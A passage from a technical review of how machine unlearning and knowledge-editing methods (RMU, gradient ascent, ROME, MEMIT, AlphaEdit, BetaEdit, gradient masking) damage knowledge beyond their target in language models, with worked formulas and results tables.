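A value of 0 means that the evaluation passages escaped, and 1 means that they suffered as much as the forget set. Above 1, the bystanders suffered more than the target. The Llama averages give

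same topic: log 3.80 / log 5.20 = 1.335 / 1.649 ≈ 0.81

other topics: log 2.42 / log 5.20 = 0.884 / 1.649 ≈ 0.54

Su and colleagues compute ρ for each pair of forget and evaluation sets, so the averages of their values may differ slightly from these. Even so, 0.54 is a poor result for targeted removal. On this scale, passages on unrelated topics suffered more than half as much damage as the forget set.

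Gradient ascent is a harsh case here because it had no retain set. NPO and UNDIAL did much less collateral damage, but they also had much less effect on the target, multiplying perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65. At the bottom of that range, ρ becomes unstable, and a tiny difference in perplexity can double it. If perplexity on the forget set is multiplied by 1.05, for example, ρ is 0.41 when perplexity elsewhere is multiplied by 1.02, and 0.80 when it is multiplied by 1.04.

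Perplexity also counts every token, including "the" and "of", so it can rise because a model writes less fluently without forgetting any facts. Su and colleagues checked this with multiple-choice questions about the passages, for gradient ascent on Llama:

| | Forget set | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio in this check | 4.97 | 3.49 | 2.31 |
| Accuracy before | 61.4% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
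| Accuracy after | 52.1% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Points lost | 9.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The order is again the same, but the proportions differ. Other passages on the same topic lost 39% as many points as the forget set, and passages on other topics lost 31% as many, while the perplexity ratios in the table give ρ values of 0.78 and 0.52. Perplexity seems to overstate the loss of answerable knowledge outside the forget set. It also overstates the loss within the forget set, where the model still answered more than half of the questions correctly after perplexity rose fivefold.

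### Predicting damage before unlearning

If damage depends on distance, a developer might be able to estimate it without running the unlearning. Su and colleagues trained three kinds of statistical model to predict ρ from 80 features of the forget and evaluation texts, such as their length, their vocabulary and the distance between them in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They used no data from the unlearned models as input to the predictors.

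Distance between the two sets was the strongest single feature for predicting damage, and nearer sets were damaged more. For gradient ascent on Llama, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.43 with distance measures alone and 0.54 with all the features. The extra features did not improve predictions for UNDIAL.

The harder test used a tenth topic that was not used to fit the predictors. On this topic, the best predictor for each combination of model and method accounted for 58% to 89% of the variation in ρ. But a developer would have to choose a predictor before knowing which one did best on the new topic. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the predictor that did best in cross-validation on the other nine topics accounted for 87% of the variation on those topics but only 50% on the new one.

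The reported rank correlations are also hard to reconcile. Su and colleagues report 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models in one analysis, but 0.59 on Llama in another that follows the same protocol. The predictions look good enough for choosing which forget sets to inspect first, as Su and colleagues recommend. The predictions could not replace measuring the damage afterwards, and nobody has shown that they work for RMU, which the study did not include.

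### Differences that nobody thought to test for

Each of these searches looks for a particular kind of failure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Quintin Pope and colleagues, describes an audit that does not specify in advance how the original and altered models might differ. Both models answer the same group of related prompts, and GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each and describes the differences. Another model, Qwen3, is then given this description and a new answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the original model.

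A good description should lead to higher ratings for the original model's answers. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the altered one. They keep a description only if its AUC is significantly above 0.5, the value for guessing, after correcting for the number of descriptions they tried. To check the method, they instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism, and identified the persona in every run using prompts on unrelated topics.

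These are the average numbers of descriptions that passed, over three runs:

| Prompts | Descriptions tried | Passed after ten factual edits | Passed after unlearning Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37.3 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA questions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

One edit taught the model that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, and another placed someone else's death in Tajikistan. The edited model then brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts, and described film actors as exiles and political prisoners. It also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires. A conventional test of its agreement with the personality statements found an average change of only about 1.5 percentage points.

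After the Harry Potter unlearning, the model more often left sentences about real people and institutions unfinished, or completed them vaguely or wrongly. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was small (the highest AUC was 0.644) and did not appear with the personality statements.

The unlearning result also depends on the judge. About ten descriptions passed across all the prompts with Qwen3 as the judge, but only one passed when Pope and colleagues used a Gemini model instead, and two passed with GPT-5-nano. These drops weaken the result less than they seem to, because the judge isn't told which model wrote an answer, so a weak judge is more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one. The wording of the descriptions is a stronger reason for doubt, since most of them combine several claims and can pass because one of those claims is right. For example,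 the audit also found that the edited model was more willing to justify deception, but the AUC for that description was only 0.58, and the same description mentioned religious and psychological language that could have let the judge identify the model.

### Comparing the models from the inside

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, look for damage in a model's activations rather than its answers. Their method, MNEME, runs ordinary text through the original and altered models and records the activations a_o and a_a at one layer. It then learns to rebuild both from a shared list of features:

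z = TopK(encoder(a_o, a_a))

rebuilt a_o = z · D_o

rebuilt a_a = z · D_a

TopK sets all but the strongest features to zero so that each feature has a chance of representing a recognizable concept, such as statistical significance. D_o and D_a describe how each feature contributes to the activations of the original and altered models. If a feature contributes a lot in the original model but little in the altered one, the intervention suppressed it.

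A large Llama model describes what the texts that most activate each feature have in common, and a language model shortens the description to a label such as "religion". Kassem and colleagues did this for three models after RMU unlearning on WMDP and compared the labels with the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen. They report accuracies of 96% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, though their abstract gives 95% as the best result. Choosing subjects at random gave 47%.

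High accuracy can hide missed damage if most subjects are unharmed. In a separate experiment on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, MNEME was 92% accurate but identified only 63% of the damaged subjects. Kassem and colleagues report only accuracy for the unlearning experiments. MNEME would be most useful for finding losses that no benchmark covers, but the comparison with MMLU could also confirm only losses that MMLU had detected.

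Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the language model may describe a feature wrongly. However, they found that retraining on texts that strongly activate the affected features partly reversed the side effects, which suggests some connection between the features and the damage. But RMU distorts activations directly, so one cannot tell from a suppressed feature whether the knowledge is gone.

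MNEME did worst on the largest of the three models, and Kassem and colleagues suggest that knowledge is more entangled in larger models. Three models from two families are too few to establish that pattern. The text-only models in all of these searches had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in public use. A larger model might have enough capacity to store related knowledge separately, or it might have more connections that an update could disturb.

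## How changing single facts can damage a whole model

Unlearning tries to remove a whole field of knowledge, so some damage to neighbouring fields is unsurprising. Knowledge editing has a much smaller target, often a single fact, and the best-known methods calculate exactly which weights to change and by how much. Even so, in the audit by Pope and colleagues, ten factual edits made a model bring up Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts. Other edits have left models unable to write a sentence.

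### A layer as a lookup table

Many editing methods, called locate-then-edit methods, find the part of a model that supplies a fact and rewrite that part. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, looks up facts. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens of the subject's name. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

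Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which contains two weight matrices. The first helps turn the activation at a token into a vector k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into another vector v, the value, so that Wk = v. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which the key represents the subject and the value carries the information stored in the model about it, including the city.

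To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the subject's key, k\*, and a new value, v\*. It takes k\* as the average key over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. It finds v\* by searching for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Then it changes the matrix:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. It shows which directions keys tend to point in. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the edited layer returns exactly the value that ROME computed.

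### How much of an edit reaches other facts

The same matrix also serves every other key. Multiplying the update by some other key k gives

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change made at the edited key, k\*, and the fraction is the share of that change that also occurs at k. Suppose C is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is then 0.6/1, so 60% of the change at k\* also occurs at k. The 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys, and the same kind of dot product made RMU disturb harmless text.

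C reduces leaks along directions that many keys share. For example, if k\* = (1, 1) and k = (1, 0), half of the edit leaks when C is the identity. If the sampled keys are larger in the first direction, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the leak falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. ROME's update has the smallest total squared effect on the sampled keys of any update that makes the edit, but a small total can include a large effect on a few keys.

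The fraction can exceed 100%. For example, if C is the identity and k\* = (1, 0), the key (3, 1) receives three times the change made at the target. An edit can therefore disturb another subject more than the one it targets, especially when k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is small.

Other facts about the edited subject are most at risk. GPT-2 reads from left to right, and ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject's name. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" are identical up to that token, so they have the same key and the leak is 100%. When ROME edits the location, it can protect the fact about the designer only through its choice of v\*. The search for v\* penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", but this gives little protection to the model's other facts about the building.

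The formula describes the output of one layer, and later layers may amplify the disturbance or be unaffected by it. A 60% leak therefore does not mean that the model gets 60% of the questions about the other subject wrong.

### Collapse after one edit or a hundred

In 2024, several groups looked for damage well beyond the edited subjects. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. Scores on eight general abilities, including arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis, tended to fall as edits accumulated. KN, which alters the individual neurons that seem most responsible for a fact, did the most damage. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task, although it changed less than 1% of the model's parameters.

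Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the weight changes. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 20% of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original size, and after 15 edits that share rose to 73%. Their method, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. Edits kept over 94% of their effectiveness, and the model retained most general abilities better, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

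Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit could wreck a model. They took edits from CounterFact, a large set of false statements for testing editors, and applied each one separately to the original model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. Out of many thousands of edits tried, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B. They then applied 107 edits in a row to Llama 2, using either these hard cases or ordinary ones.

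| Llama 2 7B after ROME | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 68.1 |
| Most damaging single edit | 7,751 | 50.9 | 26.1 | 0.1 |
| 107 ordinary edits | 38 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| 107 hard edits | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 54.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely ending to a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict a passage's last word. In these runs, the choice of facts mattered far more than their number.

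In most of the hard cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". For Llama 2, the subjects were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." The weights changed much more in a collapsed Llama 2 model than in a stable one. ROME's formula would produce such large changes if k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* were unusually small, but Yang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

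They recommend perplexity as a warning sign because it takes only a few dozen sentences to measure and tracked benchmark scores closely in all three models. The usual check, called locality, measures whether the model still gives the same answers to a few unrelated questions. GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score after an edit about the manufacturer of a product called Motion, but its PIQA score was 54.6%, close to guessing. After an edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, it had the worst possible locality score, but its PIQA score was 70.8%, the same as before the edit. Perplexity would have revealed the damage in the first case, though it is too coarse to detect the loss of a few facts.

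Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, a different team from the one behind WMDP, made longer sequences of edits. These are their scores for Llama 2 7B:

| ROME edits | MMLU | BBH (varied reasoning) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 14.4 | 59.2 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 38.2 | 14.9 | 56.3 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
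| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

An MMLU score of 0.1%, far below chance, means the model had stopped giving usable answers, even if knowledge remained in its weights. After 10,000 edits, the models Li and colleagues tested answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

Li and colleagues conclude that editing affects different abilities about equally. That is true after 100 ROME edits, when almost none of the model's abilities remain, but not after 50, when the model had lost 29% of its original score on BBH and 71% on GSM8K.

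The collapsed model's scores even rose on two safety tests, from 25.2% to 27.3% on TruthfulQA and from 42.8% to 49.8% on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements. Li and colleagues scored these tests from the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, so a model that could no longer write an answer still received a score.

The point of collapse varied widely between methods and models. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, left Llama 2's MMLU score at 44.3% after 100 edits and at zero after 500. A related method, PMET, barely affected Llama 2 after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral 7B's score to zero within 20. The evidence conflicts for MEND, which trains a helper network to predict weight changes. Li and colleagues saw almost no harm to Llama 2 after 1,000 edits, while Yang and colleagues found the same model scoring at chance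 level after 107 ordinary ones. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the edits had worked, and edits that did very little would also leave the scores intact.

### Why later edits do more damage

General abilities usually decline slowly at first and then quickly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, explain this with the edited matrix's condition number. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and the condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest:

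κ = σ_max / σ_min

Suppose W stretches the first direction by 10 and the second by 1. The key (1, 0) then retrieves the value (10, 0). If an edit shifts that value by 1 in the second direction, the error is 10% of the value's length. To cancel it, the key would have to move by 1 in the second direction, which is 100% of the key's length. The relative change is ten times larger because W has a condition number of 10.

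Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit, which rises with κ, on how far a key must move to keep retrieving its old value after an edit. In their tests on LLaMA-2 7B, σ_min hardly changed, but σ_max kept growing because updates that point in similar directions add up. Repeating the same edit N times would make the largest stretch of the combined update N times as large. For real edits with ROME, the largest stretch was 7 after 10 edits, 16 after 100 and 58 after 200. For MEMIT, it was 7, 23 and 935 after the same numbers of edits.

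Their remedy, PRUNE, adds up all the updates and shrinks any stretch σ̂ that exceeds the largest stretch in the original matrix:

new stretch = log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σ_max) + σ_max

With α = 2 and σ_max = 8, a stretch of 64 becomes 6 − 3 + 8 = 11. After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2's scores on general tasks were close to zero without PRUNE and close to their original values with it. PRUNE did less to preserve the edits in a harder test that changed the definitions of concepts. After 200 ROME edits, the model recalled 36% of the new definitions with PRUNE and 10% without it.

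These results support the explanation but do not isolate the effect of the condition number. PRUNE also makes the total update smaller, which should reduce the damage under Gu and colleagues' account too. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the damage, and a higher limit does not guarantee more damage.

It is also unclear whether editing damages larger models less. Ma and colleagues found that 300 MEMIT edits hardly affected GPT-2 XL but reduced the performance of the larger LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 nearly to zero. Li and colleagues concluded from the Pythia models that larger models are damaged less, but their ROME results fit that conclusion poorly. After ten edits, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia still scored 25.5% on MMLU, while the 12-billion-parameter one scored 2.6%. All the Pythia models had started near 25%, which is what guessing would score, so these results show only whether a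 model could still answer.

### Damage to a map of related things

Weight changes do not show what happens to the model's representations. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this with an artificial world whose structure they knew completely. It had 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in a circle in three different random orders. In each circle, every entity had eight relations, one to each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. They trained a small two-layer model on sequences of linked entities, such as "1, four steps clockwise in circle I, 4".

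The model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each circle. It could also work out facts that it had never seen directly, and its activations for the entities formed rings that matched the circles. Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts with ROME and measured how far the edit distorted the distances between entities:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the table of distances between every pair of entities' activations, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If three entities start at distance 1 from each other and an edit moves one of them to distance 2 from the other two, R is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

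Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. For edits that introduced a false fact, the damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one. An error of one step lowered recall by about 2 points, with an average R of 1.8. An error of three steps lowered it by 75 to 77 points, with R around 26. Across corrective edits, R accounted for 90.5% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering".

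They then tried MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, whose activations for the months of the year also form a ring. The edits taught it wrong answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. The answers were one, two or three months too early, depending on the run. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model did worse on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Every run made 36 edits, so the number of edits can't explain the difference.

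The experiments do not settle whether the distortion causes the loss of accuracy. A more distant answer probably also requires a larger weight change, which could distort the ring and harm accuracy separately. R also depends on scale, so an edit that doubled every distance would give an R of 1 even though the ring had kept its shape. Nishi and colleagues see the effect of edit distance as strong evidence for a causal link, but say they have not proved one.

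### Protecting chosen facts

Shrinking an update limits the damage everywhere, but it doesn't protect any particular fact. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, does that by restricting where the update can go. It collects the keys of facts to protect in a matrix K₀ and builds a projection P that removes every component lying along those keys, so that PK₀ = 0. It then applies an update of the form ΔP:

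(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

If the change Δ is restricted to the null space of the protected keys, those keys retrieve exactly the same values as before, however large Δ is. Ronchetti's unlearning method uses the same idea to protect harmless activations.

The projection protects chosen keys, but it can increase the effect of an edit on others. In the earlier example, with k\* = (1, 0) and C as the identity, ROME multiplies the change in value by the row (1, 0), so the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change and (0, 1) receives none. To protect (0.6, 0.8), the smallest suitable update uses the row (1, −0.75) instead. The edited key still receives the whole change, and the protected key receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But (0, 1), which ROME had left unchanged, now receives 75% of the change in the opposite direction. If a researcher also wanted to protect (0, 1), no edit would be possible in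 this two-dimensional example.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but the keys of ordinary text use all of them to some extent. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the exact null space then contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the protected keys use very little as unused, so each edit slightly disturbs the protected facts. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, these disturbances added up and often exceeded those of MEMIT, which doesn't use a null-space projection.

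The sample of keys is another weakness. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a projection estimated from a finite sample is only approximate, and *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) argues that the sample falls far short of covering unrelated knowledge. The second paper also warns that the null space may run out of room as edits accumulate.

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, restores a penalty for disturbing the protected keys. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits. Protecting earlier edits also helps general abilities, because it stops new updates from accumulating along the same directions and so keeps the total change to the weights smaller.

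### Ten thousand edits

Null-space methods have raised the number of edits that models can survive from dozens to thousands. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits, in batches of 100. General abilities stayed stable up to 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported. By 10,000, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from over 0.8 to under 0.1. (Both are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.)

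AlphaEdit also often failed on some newer designs. On CounterFact, only 45% of edits worked for Gemma 2 2B and 49% for Phi-3, compared with 99.8% for Qwen2.5 3B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that edits failed on Gemma because it rescales the edited layer's output before passing it on, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for.

Some of Suresh and Hariharan's other results are hard to interpret. They count an edit as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. All four models they tested at 5,000 edits scored 48% or 49%, but GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000. They leave open whether GPT-J recovered or the evaluation went wrong. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, while scores based on probabilities matched those in the original paper. They could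 not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

Liu and colleagues made their edits one at a time, which damages a model more than making them in batches. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 97% after 300 edits to zero by 5,000. With BetaEdit, 73% of edits still worked after 10,000, and 79% did on Qwen3 4B. However, these results depend on each edit having a different subject. When Liu and colleagues stored edits at the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", many edits had similar keys. Llama 3 broke down completely within 2,000 edits, even though the method protected earlier edits. They expect similar trouble from editing many facts about one subject.

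*FedAlphaEdit* names two more successors, EvoEdit, which lets the null space change over time, and LOKI, which doesn't use a stored memory. But the models in all these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about long edit sequences on the largest current models.

### Related facts and general breakdown

After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits from the CounterFact dataset, Llama 3 8B still did well on general tasks, but its score on neighbouring facts had fallen from 89% to 69%. CounterFact tests these facts with questions about the same relation for a closely related subject. Another dataset, ZsRE, uses less closely matched comparison questions, and after edits from it the score went from 32% to 33%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with edits leaking mostly to similar keys.

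BetaEdit shows the same split over longer sequences. It counts a neighbouring fact as preserved only if the model ranks the right answer above every alternative, so the starting scores are low.

| Model | Edits | Neighbouring facts, before → after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 13.9 → 8.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 14.0 → 3.8 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 21.6 → 15.1 | 59.0 |
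| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 21.8 → 10.2 | 57.4 |

Qwen3 lost almost three quarters of its score on neighbouring facts, while its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points between 5,000 and 10,000 edits. When Liu and colleagues removed BetaEdit's leak penalty, both models' MMLU scores had fallen to 10 by 5,000 edits, and none of the edits worked.

The first pattern gives some information about the model. If editing one subject disturbs another much more than it disturbs the rest, the two probably have similar keys in the edited layer. A breakdown gives almost no information, because it looks much the same whatever the edit was about. In Nishi and colleagues' artificial world, false facts about one circle damaged the other two just as much, although the circles shared only their entities.

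When an edit breaks the whole model, a lower score on a test also doesn't show that the test measures the edited knowledge. After Yang and colleagues edited into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, its scores on three general tasks fell almost to the level of guessing, even though those tasks don't measure knowledge of who owns Twitter.

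## Experiments that vary entanglement itself

Unlearning and editing tend to do the most damage to knowledge close to their target. Researchers usually attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the model uses some of the same representations, pathways or weights for the target and for knowledge near it, so an update aimed at one also changes the other. This is plausible, but neighbouring subjects also share vocabulary, sources and difficulty, and any of these could contribute to the damage. To find out whether entanglement causes collateral damage, a researcher has to make two subjects more or less entangled in a model and see whether the damage changes.

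### Why earlier studies could not isolate entanglement

Unlearning involves a model, a choice of data and an algorithm. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, by Evžen Wybitul, Tim Rudner and Christian Schroeder de Witt, points out that earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and varied the data or the algorithm.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, varied the data. They worked with image classifiers and compared the spread within the retain and forget sets with the distance between them:

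ES = (s_R + s_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

Here μ_R, μ_F and μ are the average activations for the retain set, the forget set and all the training images, and s is the average squared distance of a set's activations from their own average. Suppose two equally large sets each have s = 1. The entanglement score is 2/4, or 0.5, if their averages are 4 apart, and 2/0.25, or 8, if they are 1 apart.

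Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from μ and drew three forget sets of 3,000 images each from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the sets' entanglement scores averaged 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Every algorithm did worse on the highly entangled set than on less entangled ones. Algorithms that teach the model wrong labels did especially badly, perhaps because a wrong label for one image spreads to its close neighbours in the retain set.

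However, the three forget sets contained different images. Images far from the average may be less typical or harder to classify, and Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning gets harder when the model has memorized the forget images more strongly. The same doubt applies to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), which found that retain texts lost more when a language model represented them similarly to the forget set.

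*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) varied the algorithm, adding a term that pushes the activations for forget texts away from those for other texts. In one test this cut an entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1. But the extra term might improve unlearning for reasons other than lower entanglement. In a further experiment, which came closer to varying the model, the researchers reshaped the representations without any forgetting objective and then ran an ordinary unlearning method. The method worked better than it had without the reshaping. But the reshaping used the forget texts, so it may have weakened the target knowledge before the unlearning began.

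### Controlling which weights a text can change

Wybitul and colleagues needed models trained on the same texts but differing in entanglement. They produced these models with a training technique that other researchers had designed for removing knowledge.

In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and all the weights are then adjusted a little. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks or rescales parts of the gradient depending on the text, so a researcher can decide which part of the network learns from which data.

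The routed part can also pick up related material that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one coordinate of the activations. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" as well as "California".

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It masks the gradients of the weights directly, where the original method masked gradients as they passed back through activations. In its simplest form, the change to a weight is

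change = −η · m · gradient

where η is the step size and m is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small biology subnetwork in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model. It had one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in its feed-forward part. They then trained the model on English Wikipedia in three ways:

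| Training text | Treatment | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Masking blocks changes outside the subnetwork | Biology subnetwork |
| A random 10% of other texts | Training switches the subnetwork off | All the others |
| The other 90% | Ordinary training | All |

Training on the biology articles updates only the subnetwork, and the random 10% trains the rest of the model to work without the subnetwork. Setting the subnetwork's weights to zero after training removes much of the model's biology knowledge and leaves most other knowledge in place.

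Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a subnetwork for Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, so these could change any weight. After they deleted the subnetwork, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled number. In a similar model, even with masking turned off, Spanish text produced much stronger gradients relative to weight size inside the subnetwork than outside it.

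### Six models trained on the same encyclopedia

Wybitul and colleagues used the same architecture and the same Wikipedia text, about 3.7 billion tokens, but never deleted the subnetwork. They used masking for its side effect of making the model represent biology less like other subjects. They trained six models, masking during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. The masked steps came last because, if they had been scattered through training, absorption would have separated biology substantially even at low percentages.

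They divided the articles into three groups. Biology, with about 3.7% of the tokens, was the forget set. Medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment formed an adjacent group. The remaining subjects, such as history, geography and culture, made up the retain set.

To check that masking had worked, they took 1,024 texts from each group and averaged the final-layer activations over each text, giving one point per text. They then compared the groups using the entanglement score from Zhao and colleagues, maximum mean discrepancy, and the sliced Wasserstein distance. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the averages of two clouds of points after a transformation that also makes differences in shape count. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions. By all three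 measures, biology separated further from the other groups as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a more entangled cluster (0, 20 and 40%) and a less entangled one (60, 80 and 100%).

Wybitul and colleagues then tried to unlearn biology from every model with three methods, without giving the methods any information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is gradient ascent with somewhat more weight on tokens the model predicts confidently, plus ordinary training on retain texts. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) doesn't use the forget texts in its loss at all:

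L_WDR = loss on retain texts − λ · (root-mean-square change in the weights)

One method rewards the model for moving its weights away from their original values while staying good at the retained subjects, so whatever the retain texts don't protect tends to disappear. The remaining method, RMU, scrambles activations on forget texts.

They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The cost is the rise in loss on the other subjects at that point. For each model and method they tried four to six settings, with five runs of each, and used the settings with the best trade-offs. These are the costs for the model without masking, relative to the least entangled models:

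| Method | Cost to retained subjects | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| WDR | About 1.3 times higher; error bars overlap | Same order; error bars overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times higher | No clear order |

The adjacent subjects are a harder test because they are closest to biology and none of the methods protected them by training on them. The WGA result still holds for these subjects, which makes it the strongest evidence in the experiment. With WGA, the models also split into the same two clusters as they did under the entanglement measures.

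The RMU result is weaker than its ratio suggests. RMU harmed performance on retained subjects only about a hundredth as much as WDR did, so even the most entangled model lost very little. Also, the entanglement measures put the model with 20% masking in the more entangled cluster, but RMU harmed it about as little as it harmed the models in the less entangled cluster.

Wybitul and colleagues do not explain the exception. They measured entanglement in the final layer, but RMU scrambled activations in a middle layer and changed weights only there and in the two layers before it. The exception could have arisen because the 20% model's representations had already separated at that depth. It could also be due to chance, since there was only one model for each level of masking. The five runs show how much the unlearning varies, but not how much two models trained with 20% masking would differ.

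WDR may show a smaller effect because it pushes every weight away from its starting value, including weights unrelated to biology. Much of its damage would then depend little on what biology shares with other subjects.

### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot change entanglement alone". They changed the training procedure, which changed entanglement and possibly other properties of the model, so their experiment on the causes of collateral damage is itself somewhat fat-handed. In Woodward's terms, masking is the intervention, entanglement is X and the collateral damage from unlearning is Y. If masking also affects the damage other than through entanglement, it violates his condition M2.

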